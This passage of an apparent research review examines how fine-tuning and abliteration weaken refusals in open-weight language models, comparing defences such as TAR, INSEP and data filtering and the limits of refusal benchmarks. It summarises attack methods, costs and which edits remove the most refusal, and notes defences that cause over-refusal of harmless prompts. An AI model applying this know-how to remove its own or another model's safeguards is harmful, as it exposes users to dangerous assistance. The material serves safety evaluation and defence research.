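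The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the data. Three of the datasets were collections of varied instructions with helpful answers, and training on these with low-rank adapters weakened refusals by 10 points or more in 54 of 63 versions of the seven main models. The other two datasets, maths word problems and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by only a few points, though the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, weakened refusals more than adapters did. On the instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 0.7% of harmful requests to answering 34–59% with an adapter and 54–84% with full fine-tuning.

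*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for smaller models. Averaged over seven sets of harmful prompts, refusal rates were lower in 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models than in the originals. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of training data.

| Original model and its average refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
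|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 80% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 78% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 70% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, 66% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code barely lowered one model's score but lowered another's by nearly two thirds of the 100-point scale, so the effect can't be predicted from the dataset alone. Each entry also comes from a single training run, and results vary between runs. Cao and colleagues repeated every combination of model, dataset and method with three random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples. Compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with adapters, some seeds crossed the 10-point line and others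 didn't. Two companies could therefore use the same training procedure and data, and only one of them end up with a model that passes. A certificate would have to rest on tests of the finished weights, not on approval of the training procedure.

After fine-tuning, a model still has the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on its answer. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might refuse less after fine-tuning because they forget which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, which they trained on each original model and applied unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last word-piece of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The separation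 shrank only just before the answer begins, and it shrank most in the models that had lost the most refusal. A certificate based on whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would therefore pass models that answer most of the harmful ones.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without measurably harming the model's performance on its task. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, tested whether general damage to the model was the cause, because its first fine-tune made the model worse at the task it was being trained on. Applying only a quarter of the change to the weights still raised the rate of harmful responses in Korean by 4.0 points, with no detectable loss on the task. Random changes as large as the full update had no detectable effect on that rate. A second fine-tune, on news summaries, clearly improved the summaries but raised the Korean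 rate by 4.5 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.2. A company that tracks only task performance could therefore see it improve while refusals weaken.

Case studies by Seth and colleagues suggest how fine-tuning for business use might affect refusal. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decisions improved. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a buyer might accept. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful lending decisions, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The original model already did poorly on these prompts, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause. In a second case, fine-tuning a clinical assistant on 8,000 medical consultations left its exam results unchanged but cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful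 prompts from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Results for other medical models are mostly similar. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for the original. At 32 billion parameters, the fine-tune scored 4.85 and the original 6.40. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three families of medical models and a consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical.

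A company whose model fails the test can also try to repair it. Llama-3.2-3B originally refused 78.1% of the harmful prompts. Training on code lowered that to an average of 13.6%, and Seth and colleagues raised it to 99.1% with further training. A model that refuses so much more than the original may also be refusing harmless requests, which the average doesn't measure. Another repair method left a model unable to solve any of the maths problems it was tested on. A standard should therefore treat a repair as another modification and require the whole test again.

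### Defences built in before release

Repairs don't help against someone who wants to remove the refusals. The original developer can instead try to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. TAR does this by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights so that the safeguards would survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, describes tests against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. The testing was unusually thorough, though some of the attacks were included only because they had broken earlier versions of TAR.

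In TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. Averaged over the hostile attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful prompts, compared with 10% for the undefended model. That is a real gain, but TAR also reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Answers in the wrong format explain only part of the drop, since the score rose only to 0.24 when Hossain and colleagues had a language model read the answers for their meaning. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much of its ability to bring its worst-case score down to 0.76.

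CRL, a defence that trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, had a more useful result. The average score under hostile attacks was 0.85 with or without it, but under benign fine-tuning CRL lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.26 and left MMLU-Pro accuracy about the same. It might therefore still be useful to customers who want to keep the refusals.

Those results come from hardened models that each defence's inventors had published. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after hostile attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others, including CRL and Booster, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and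 had no effect on the other two.

How well a defence such as Booster works can depend on the attack. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. Hossain and colleagues tested it against their full attack and, because its inventors had a weaker attacker in mind, against an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the Llama 3 base model both had a harmfulness score of 0.56 after the weaker attack. With its settings tuned against that attack, Booster cut Qwen's score to 0.07 but the Llama model's only to 0.41. After the full attack, every version of Booster they tried scored 0.82 or more.

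A dataset with 2% harmful examples looks more like a company's carelessly cleaned customer logs than an attacker's work. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B might therefore support a narrow claim about accidental contamination, if other testers could reproduce it on more models. Attackers have no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute their data, so the result can't support a claim about them.

TamperBench and TamperTest appear to give conflicting results on which defences work. The table compares them for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Representation rerouting scrambles the internal states that harmful requests produce.

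| Defence | Refusal rate after hostile attacks, Hossain and colleagues | TamperTest score, Dahlgren and Muhamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.316 (Llama 3.1) |
| Latent adversarial training | about 9–13% | 0.321 |
| Representation rerouting | about 9–13% | 0.297 |
| TAR | 38% | 0.145 |

TAR is the best of the four in one column and the worst in the other, mainly because TamperTest penalises its lost ability and gives no credit for refusals. TamperBench compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so ability the model had already lost to TAR doesn't count against it. The TAR model in TamperTest's sample configuration also has "Bio" in its name, which suggests that its makers trained it to withhold biology knowledge in particular.

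There is no good evidence that latent adversarial training preserves refusals. After TamperBench's attacks, the model hardened with it refused about as rarely as the undefended one. The hardened model had a tiny lead in TamperTest, but over a model from a later generation, Llama 3.1, so the difference could come from the generation as easily as from the defence. TamperTest also attacked with one main set of training settings, while TamperBench searched for the most damaging settings.

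### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might do better to limit the dangerous knowledge a model learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The tenfold advantage for filtering that the UK AI Security Institute reported comes from this study.

The filter used a list of terms related to hazardous biology. Its strictest version removed any document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a trained classifier to identify harmless documents and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

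O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge more carefully than most. They noticed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP, although random guessing should give 25%. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also rewrote the test so that the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On the rewritten test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

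They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (word-pieces) of text about hazardous biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, whereas the same text quickly undid representation rerouting. The Wikipedia result may matter more to a company that customises models.

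The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at the rental price of $3 an hour used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker would pay that only if nobody had already assembled the data. Another objection, described in the previous section, is that the way a model stores its weights can account for this kind of resistance.

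The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the testers included a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence the testers had. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes a related objection to the whole field, that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources than they need to retrain it, so resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

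For a certificate about refusals, the more serious limit is that filtering doesn't preserve them. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but fails for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) hypothesizes that filtering could also shape tendencies. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training, so that study reports no refusal rate.

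More recently, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, then added a suppression step that used some of those documents at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To measure resistance, they counted how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. At about one billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model 2.09 million, or 20 times as many. A model trained with individual words filtered out, instead of whole documents, needed 0.23 million. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, but suppression also removed some of the models' knowledge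 of biology.

The 2.09 million tokens are about twenty times the 0.10 million after which filtering alone failed here, but less than 1% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The models here were smaller and the subject was different, but the two teams also defined recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, long before it can answer hard questions about their contents. A certificate of resistance to a given number of tokens would mean little unless it also specified what the attacker had to recover.

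## How much refusal survives abliteration?

Abliterating a model means comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then editing the weights to suppress whatever leads to refusal. Young ran automated searches for effective edits on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. On one processor, the simpler kinds of search took a median of 18 minutes and the most elaborate kind took 81 minutes, which would cost about $1 and $4 at the $3 an hour used earlier.

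The same study is the most direct measurement of how much refusal these edits leave behind. Young wanted to check a removal-tool developer's claim that the usual edits work well on older models but increasingly fail on the latest ones. If so, a model developer could expect some protection simply from releasing a newer model.

### One model, four answers

Young took five pairs of open-weight models, each an earlier and a later release from the same family, published 9 to 23 months apart. Four pairs (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small) are of similar, fairly large size. The fifth is the small Qwen pair discussed earlier.

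Each edit is either narrow or broad. A narrow edit removes one or a few refusal signals. A broad edit changes the weights more freely, without relying on finding a signal, until the model handles harmful requests much as it handles harmless ones. Each of the eight larger models went through three narrow edits and one broad edit.

To compare the edits fairly, Young used the same search and selection rule for each. An automated search tried 100 versions of each edit and counted how many of 100 practice prompts the model refused with each version. Young then chose the version with the fewest refusals among those that changed the model's first word on harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount. Young tested only that version on the 972 held-out harmful prompts, with WildGuard as the grader.

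One of the narrow edits produced the drop in refusal from 89.9% to 14.0% on Qwen3.8-27B mentioned earlier. The other two narrow edits left refusal at 74.3% and 38.0%, and the broad edit left it at 40.4%. All four results come from the same model, prompts, grader and search budget. Under a standard that required 50% residual refusal after abliteration, the model would pass only if the laboratory used the edit that left 74.3%.

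Even for the same edit, the amount of refusal that survives depends on how much disturbance to the model the tester tolerates. For the broad edit on Qwen3.8-27B, the best version within Young's limit on change in the first word refused 63 of the 100 practice prompts, by a simple keyword count. The best version refused 98 when the limit was halved and 21 when it was doubled. The choice of prompts and a repeat of the search can also change the result, and one publicly available abliterated version of the same model refused only 1.4% of the held-out prompts. "Residual refusal after abliteration" therefore has a definite value only once the tester specifies the edit, the search budget and the permitted damage.

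### Newer models against older ones

The table gives the percentage of held-out harmful prompts that each of the eight larger models refused. The letters stand for the same three narrow edits throughout.

| Model | Original | Narrow A | Narrow B | Narrow C | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
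| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The OLMo pair best fits the tool developer's claim. The two original models refused almost equally often, but after the narrow edits the newer model still refused 58% of the prompts on average, compared with 21% for the older one. Narrow edit B nearly eliminated refusal in the older model, while the newer one still refused 65.0% of the prompts. The broad edit left similarly little refusal in both models, so the newer model is more resistant only to narrow edits.

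Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more prompts after narrow edit A than before it. After the broad edit, it refused six of 972 prompts (0.6%), whereas the older Gemma model had still refused 26.6% after the same edit. A tester who tried only edit A on Gemma-4-31B might have concluded that Google had made refusals very hard to remove.

The newer Mistral model started with an advantage of 17.9 percentage points over the older one, but after each of Young's edits the two were within 4.3 points of each other. In the Qwen pair, the newer model kept more refusal after three of the edits and less after the fourth.

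Young had predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusal after every kind of edit. None of the four larger pairs fit this prediction, so newer models were not uniformly harder to strip of refusal. Some of the differences are uncertain because repeat searches can give quite different results and part of the Gemma pattern comes from one source of prompts. The clearest difference is the increase in OLMo's remaining refusal under narrow edits.

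A claim about the worst case depends only on the lowest edited figure in each row. Between the older and newer release, that figure rose from 3.9% to 14.0% for Qwen and from 3.6% to 10.8% for OLMo, hardly changed for Mistral, and fell from 26.6% to 0.6% for Gemma. In all ten models, including the small pair, at least one edit reduced residual refusal to 26.6% or less. A tester who used only one edit would have missed some of these minimums, because narrow edit B was the most effective on four of the eight larger models, the broad edit on three, and narrow edit C on one.

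Architecture explains part of the variation. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each edited component before passing it on, which lets some of the refusal signal back in. When Young corrected narrow edit B for this rescaling, refusal fell further in all four models. The gap between the two OLMo models shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so rescaling can't be the main reason the newer one resisted the edit.

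### What happens to general ability

Most edits did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. Young tested every version on MMLU-Pro, school maths problems, an instruction-following test and two programming tests. Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, the average of the five scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The Qwen3.8-27B version that refused only 14.0% of harmful prompts scored 0.3 points higher than the original, a difference well within the noise.

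An average can hide a larger loss on a single test. The broad edit cut OLMo-2-32B's score on one programming test from 44.0% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 30%, while its MMLU-Pro score fell only from 52.6% to 52.3%. The edited model would still fall within the utility limit that Hossain and colleagues used, a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro.

Instead of these tests, Young's selection rule relied on KL divergence, which takes much less computation. It compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to each possible first token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Tools that automate abliteration use it because a model has to produce only one token per prompt.

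In this study, the first-word check did not predict loss of ability. Across 56 edited models, its correlation with the change in benchmark scores was −0.03, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24.

The corrected edits show how badly the first-word limit can fail to detect lost ability. On Gemma-4-31B, the correction reduced residual refusal from 40.4% to 20.5%, but the model's average score fell 21.4 points below the original's, and one programming score dropped from 92.7% to about 40%. On OLMo-2-32B, the corrected edit lowered the average score by 8.1 points. Both had stayed within the limit. The damaged Gemma model's first-word divergence was 0.061, slightly smaller than the 0.069 in the uncorrected version, which had lost only about half a point of ability. First-word divergence can miss this damage because a model can begin its answer exactly as before and still make mistakes later, such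 as in the tenth line of a program.

Checking whole answers works better. Young took each original model's own answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probable they had become under the edited model. By this measure, the damaged Gemma version had moved 0.128 per token and the uncorrected one 0.007. The correlation with ability was −0.48, so the measure is useful but far from exact. The largest shift among the 42 models, 0.279, came with an average ability loss of only about two points. A laboratory can use this measure as a warning sign, but it needs the ability tests to establish that a model still works.

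### Safety training during pretraining

The models in Young's study come from different developers with different training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate what makes refusals survive. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that varied the recipe while keeping the model's size fixed at 1.7 billion parameters. It teaches safety while the model is still learning language, using methods that include filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones and adding examples of refusals. In its tests, filtering alone made the model easier to attack after benign fine-tuning on maths problems. With rewritten text and refusals added, the rate of successful attacks fell to 20.0%, the lowest of the versions compared.

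The release included intermediate versions of the model, each trained on a different mix of ingredients. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) used six of them to find out which ingredients survive abliteration. It also tested an ordinary model of the same size and three larger ones: GLM-4 (9 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). It tested all ten models with and without abliteration, for a total of 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 labelled the responses.

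A model's refusal rate before abliteration was a poor guide to how much refusal it kept. The version trained only on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but answered many of them afterwards. The version trained with every ingredient, including tags that marked harmful passages, refused most harmful prompts both before and after, and its refusal rate fell the least of the six. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that using several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant cues across the model, so removing one signal removes less of the refusal.

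That explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only a modest claim. With 50 harmful prompts, the sampling error alone is about ±11 percentage points for a model that refuses 80% of them. Agnihotri and colleagues also ran each system only once and tested just one narrow edit, which they applied while the model was running, without changing its stored weights.

### Training refusals to survive the edit

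A developer can also train a finished model further to resist abliteration. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observed that most refusals are short and formulaic, and suspected that such refusals produce a compact internal signal that is easy to find and remove. So they trained three models to give longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The training set combined 4,289 of these extended refusals with 5,711 ordinary helpful answers.

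The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions before and after abliteration. MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, measures the general ability of the models with extended refusals.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after | Extended refusals, before → after | MMLU with extended refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
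| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The training lowered MMLU accuracy by about a point or less. Abliterating the trained models did more damage in two of the three, which helps the defender because whoever makes the edit ends up with a worse model. The damage also makes refusal harder to measure. Only 89.1% of the edited Llama model's responses were coherent, and the grader sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted some gibberish as refusal. Even if it counted every incoherent response as a refusal, about 82% of all responses would still have been real refusals.

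Something similar may have happened by accident in the newer OLMo model. Young mentions evidence from a much smaller OLMo model that varying how refusals begin makes a narrow edit less effective, but didn't test that explanation on the larger models.

Another approach is to simulate the edit during training and teach the model to keep refusing afterwards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* introduces one such method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), with tests on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Abliteration succeeded on 93% of harmful prompts without a defence and on 49% with ART. Adding ART to a model already hardened with TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%. These reductions are substantial, but abliteration still succeeded on about half of the harmful prompts.

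Such results are hard to compare because the developers of each defence tested it against at most one kind of abliteration. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran a much broader test at the bank J.P. Morgan. They trained seven defences, including their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then attacked each with four kinds of weight edit and by writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

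Their own defence, INSEP, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike in the signal that abliteration relies on, which leaves a modifier little difference to measure and remove. Further training terms preserve the model's usual refusals and helpful answers.

Brugere and colleagues combine the results into one score:

$$\text{composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

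Harm is the average harmfulness score under the five attacks. Directness is the share of replies that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts the model declines. Taking the minimum prevents good grammar from making up for evasive answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages calculated from the published scores for each attack. ReFAT, like ART, trains a model to refuse while its refusal signal is suppressed, whereas AMRA disguises the signal.

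| Defence | Average harm | Harm under the worst attack | Directness | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
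| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

AMRA has the lowest harm in the table, so a ranking by harm alone would put it first, even though nearly half of its replies didn't address the question. The harm score was also misleading for latent adversarial training on Llama-3.2-1B, where it fell to 0.003 because the model had begun refusing 86% of harmless prompts.

Defences that did well in their inventors' tests often did poorly when Brugere and colleagues tested them. According to Young's review of earlier work, ReFAT had cut the success of abliteration on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In the new tests, its composite score was below that of the undefended model on five of the eight models. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model at least once. This may be partly because Brugere and colleagues ran each defence with its published settings, which suited some models badly. When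 they tuned the settings on Qwen2.5-7B, most defences improved, though the best rival to INSEP reached only 0.763.

The comparison also casts doubt on an earlier sign of resistance. Qwen3 lost no refusal in the tests by Agnihotri and colleagues. But when Brugere and colleagues attacked an undefended Qwen3 model of the same size, its composite of 0.339 was the second lowest of the eight. The single edit in the earlier study probably just worked badly on that model.

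Someone other than INSEP's inventors needs to confirm its lead. The prompts used to find the refusal signal in the attacks largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, and no attack was adapted to the defended model. All four weight edits also begin by estimating a refusal signal, which INSEP obscures. Young's broad edit doesn't need that estimate, and it was the edit that overcame the newer OLMo and Gemma models.

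Fine-tuning defeats INSEP as well. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst abliteration attack produced a harmfulness score of 0.15 with INSEP and 0.83 without it. After 100 steps of hostile fine-tuning, the scores were 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. A developer could cite the abliteration result in a claim about a named list of edits, but anyone who can edit the weights can also fine-tune them.

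## Do the test prompts cover the behaviour being certified?

A refusal rate describes a model's responses to one list of prompts. Most of the rates given so far come from a handful of English lists that test one request at a time. A company that modifies a model may have customers who write in another language, argue with the model for an hour or ask it to send emails for them. A certificate based on the usual lists protects those customers only if refusal carries over to these other uses.

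### What the common sets contain

Four public prompt sets recur in this research. StrongREJECT supplies the prompts behind the harmfulness score. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is larger and more varied. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller than HarmBench and pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was designed mainly to catch models that refuse harmless questions.

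| Set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0 | Illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, sexual content |
| HarmBench | 510 | 0 | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, general harm |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | Ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies |
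| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Unsafe counterparts of the harmless prompts |

All four prompt sets are in English, and none contains a conversation. HarmBench has the widest range of formats. 110 of its requests include an image, 100 come with a passage of background text and 100 ask for copyrighted material. StrongREJECT has no separate category for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons. HarmBench has categories for both, but not for sexual content.

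A test set can include a category of harmful requests but have too few prompts to measure how a model handles it. JailbreakBench averages ten prompts per category. A model that would answer a quarter of the requests in a category has about a 6% chance of refusing all ten. With 50 prompts, the minimum per category in StrongREJECT, the chance of refusing them all is less than one in a million.

The sets also overlap. About 10% of StrongREJECT and 18% of JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, an older collection, and another 27% of JailbreakBench comes from HarmBench and a related competition. Good results on several sets are therefore partly the same result counted more than once. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions.

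Souly and colleagues limited StrongREJECT to prompts that the latest models from the major developers refused. The set is therefore a fair test of whether once-reliable refusals survive a modification, but it leaves out requests that models refuse only some of the time. Fine-tuning may well weaken those refusals first.

### When different prompts give different verdicts

Young added 200 requests for malicious code, drawn from other public collections, to prompts from all four sets. In the Gemma pair, the two groups of prompts led to opposite conclusions. Averaged over the three narrow edits, the newer model kept 49.3 percentage points more refusal than the older one on the malicious-code prompts, but 6.8 points less on the four public sets.

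Over all 972 prompts, the newer model's advantage was 4.7 points. That figure depends on the mix of prompts and matches neither result. If Young had used 100 code prompts instead of 200, with the same results on each source, the difference would have been −0.4 points, and the newer Gemma would have looked marginally less resistant than the older one.

The OLMo pair shows the opposite pattern. The newer model kept 45.2 points more refusal on the public sets and only 4.8 points more on the code prompts. Many edited models refused none of the code prompts, which left little room for a difference. The gap between unmodified models also depends on the prompt source. The newer Qwen original's refusal rate was 43.2 points higher than its predecessor's on the code prompts, but only 5.3 points higher on the public sets.

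Requests for code seem to test something different from requests for information. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models. The models nearly always refused to give harmful information, but their refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower for matching requests for working programs. A test set made up mostly of questions could therefore give a coding assistant a high score for refusals that its users would seldom encounter.

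Young and Moody mainly examine thirteen public sets of malicious-code prompts, which contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts each. The sets mix requests for code and for information in different proportions and have no common list of categories, so refusal rates from different sets can't be compared. Even together, the sets contain little on attacks against firmware, hardware, connected devices or software supply chains.

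Hossain and colleagues checked how well StrongREJECT could stand in for other tests. When tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other tests tended to rise too. The correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.66 with the test from the Safety Gap Toolkit and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the tests score answers.

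Hossain and colleagues use these correlations to justify reporting only StrongREJECT. That is reasonable in a study of broad patterns across thousands of modified models. But a certificate concerns one model, and with a correlation of 0.54, that model could easily do well on one test and badly on another.

### Stated intent and neglected topics

Specialists in a particular harm may ask about things that general prompt sets omit. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, described the pilot of its benchmark in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, including 23 open-weight models. Each test was a single text question, with no follow-up if the model refused.

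The testers worded every request three ways: with an explicit wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. A standard that tested only openly malicious requests would miss much of this compliance.

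Refusal rates also varied by topic. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes the difference to developers building their safeguards around the questions they expected.

Overall, the models fully refused 57% of requests. Two publicly available models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100%, so the requests clearly separate such models from typical ones. They are less suited to ranking typical models, because roughly 90 graded responses per model (nearly 2,500 in total) leave a margin of error of about ten points either way on each model's refusal rate.

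Hadley describes every figure as a lower bound, because real users can rephrase a request, persist after a refusal or use a jailbreak. This is sound for how much help a determined user could get on the questions asked, but it doesn't extend to the 126 kinds of misuse that the pilot left out. Models might refuse those more or less often.

### Long conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how much difference persistence makes. They took three unmodified open-weight models and had a second copy of each play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. A classifier labelled every response safe or unsafe.

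Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth response and 15–44% by the 51st. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest rate, falling from 85% to 15% on a request for specialised medical advice.

The experiment used only two harmful requests, so it can't show how fast safety typically declines. But the share of safe responses fell in all six combinations of model and request. As the conversations went on, the simulated user's messages became milder, but the model's responses kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. They also caution that the classifier may have missed harmful aims in indirect wording.

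A standard that includes conversations has to specify whether it scores each response or each whole conversation. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of refusing each of six attempts in a conversation, and the attempts are independent. It would score 95% per response but only 74% per conversation, because that is its chance of refusing all six. In real conversations the attempts aren't independent, so a laboratory would have to measure the per-conversation rate directly.

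Testers can build conversations in large numbers. *JMedEthicBench*, the Japanese medical test, contains about 50,000. A language model wrote them by combining 1,935 harmful questions with seven strategies for moving gradually from an innocent request to a harmful one. This set suits a hospital chatbot better than any of the four common sets, but it covers only one field and one language.

### Other languages

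Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench into 17 other languages and sorted all 18 languages into four groups by how much training data exists for them. They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusal rates stayed fairly high in the two better-resourced groups and dropped sharply in the other two. Under ordinary translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the prompts in the best-resourced languages, but over 70% in the two less-resourced groups.

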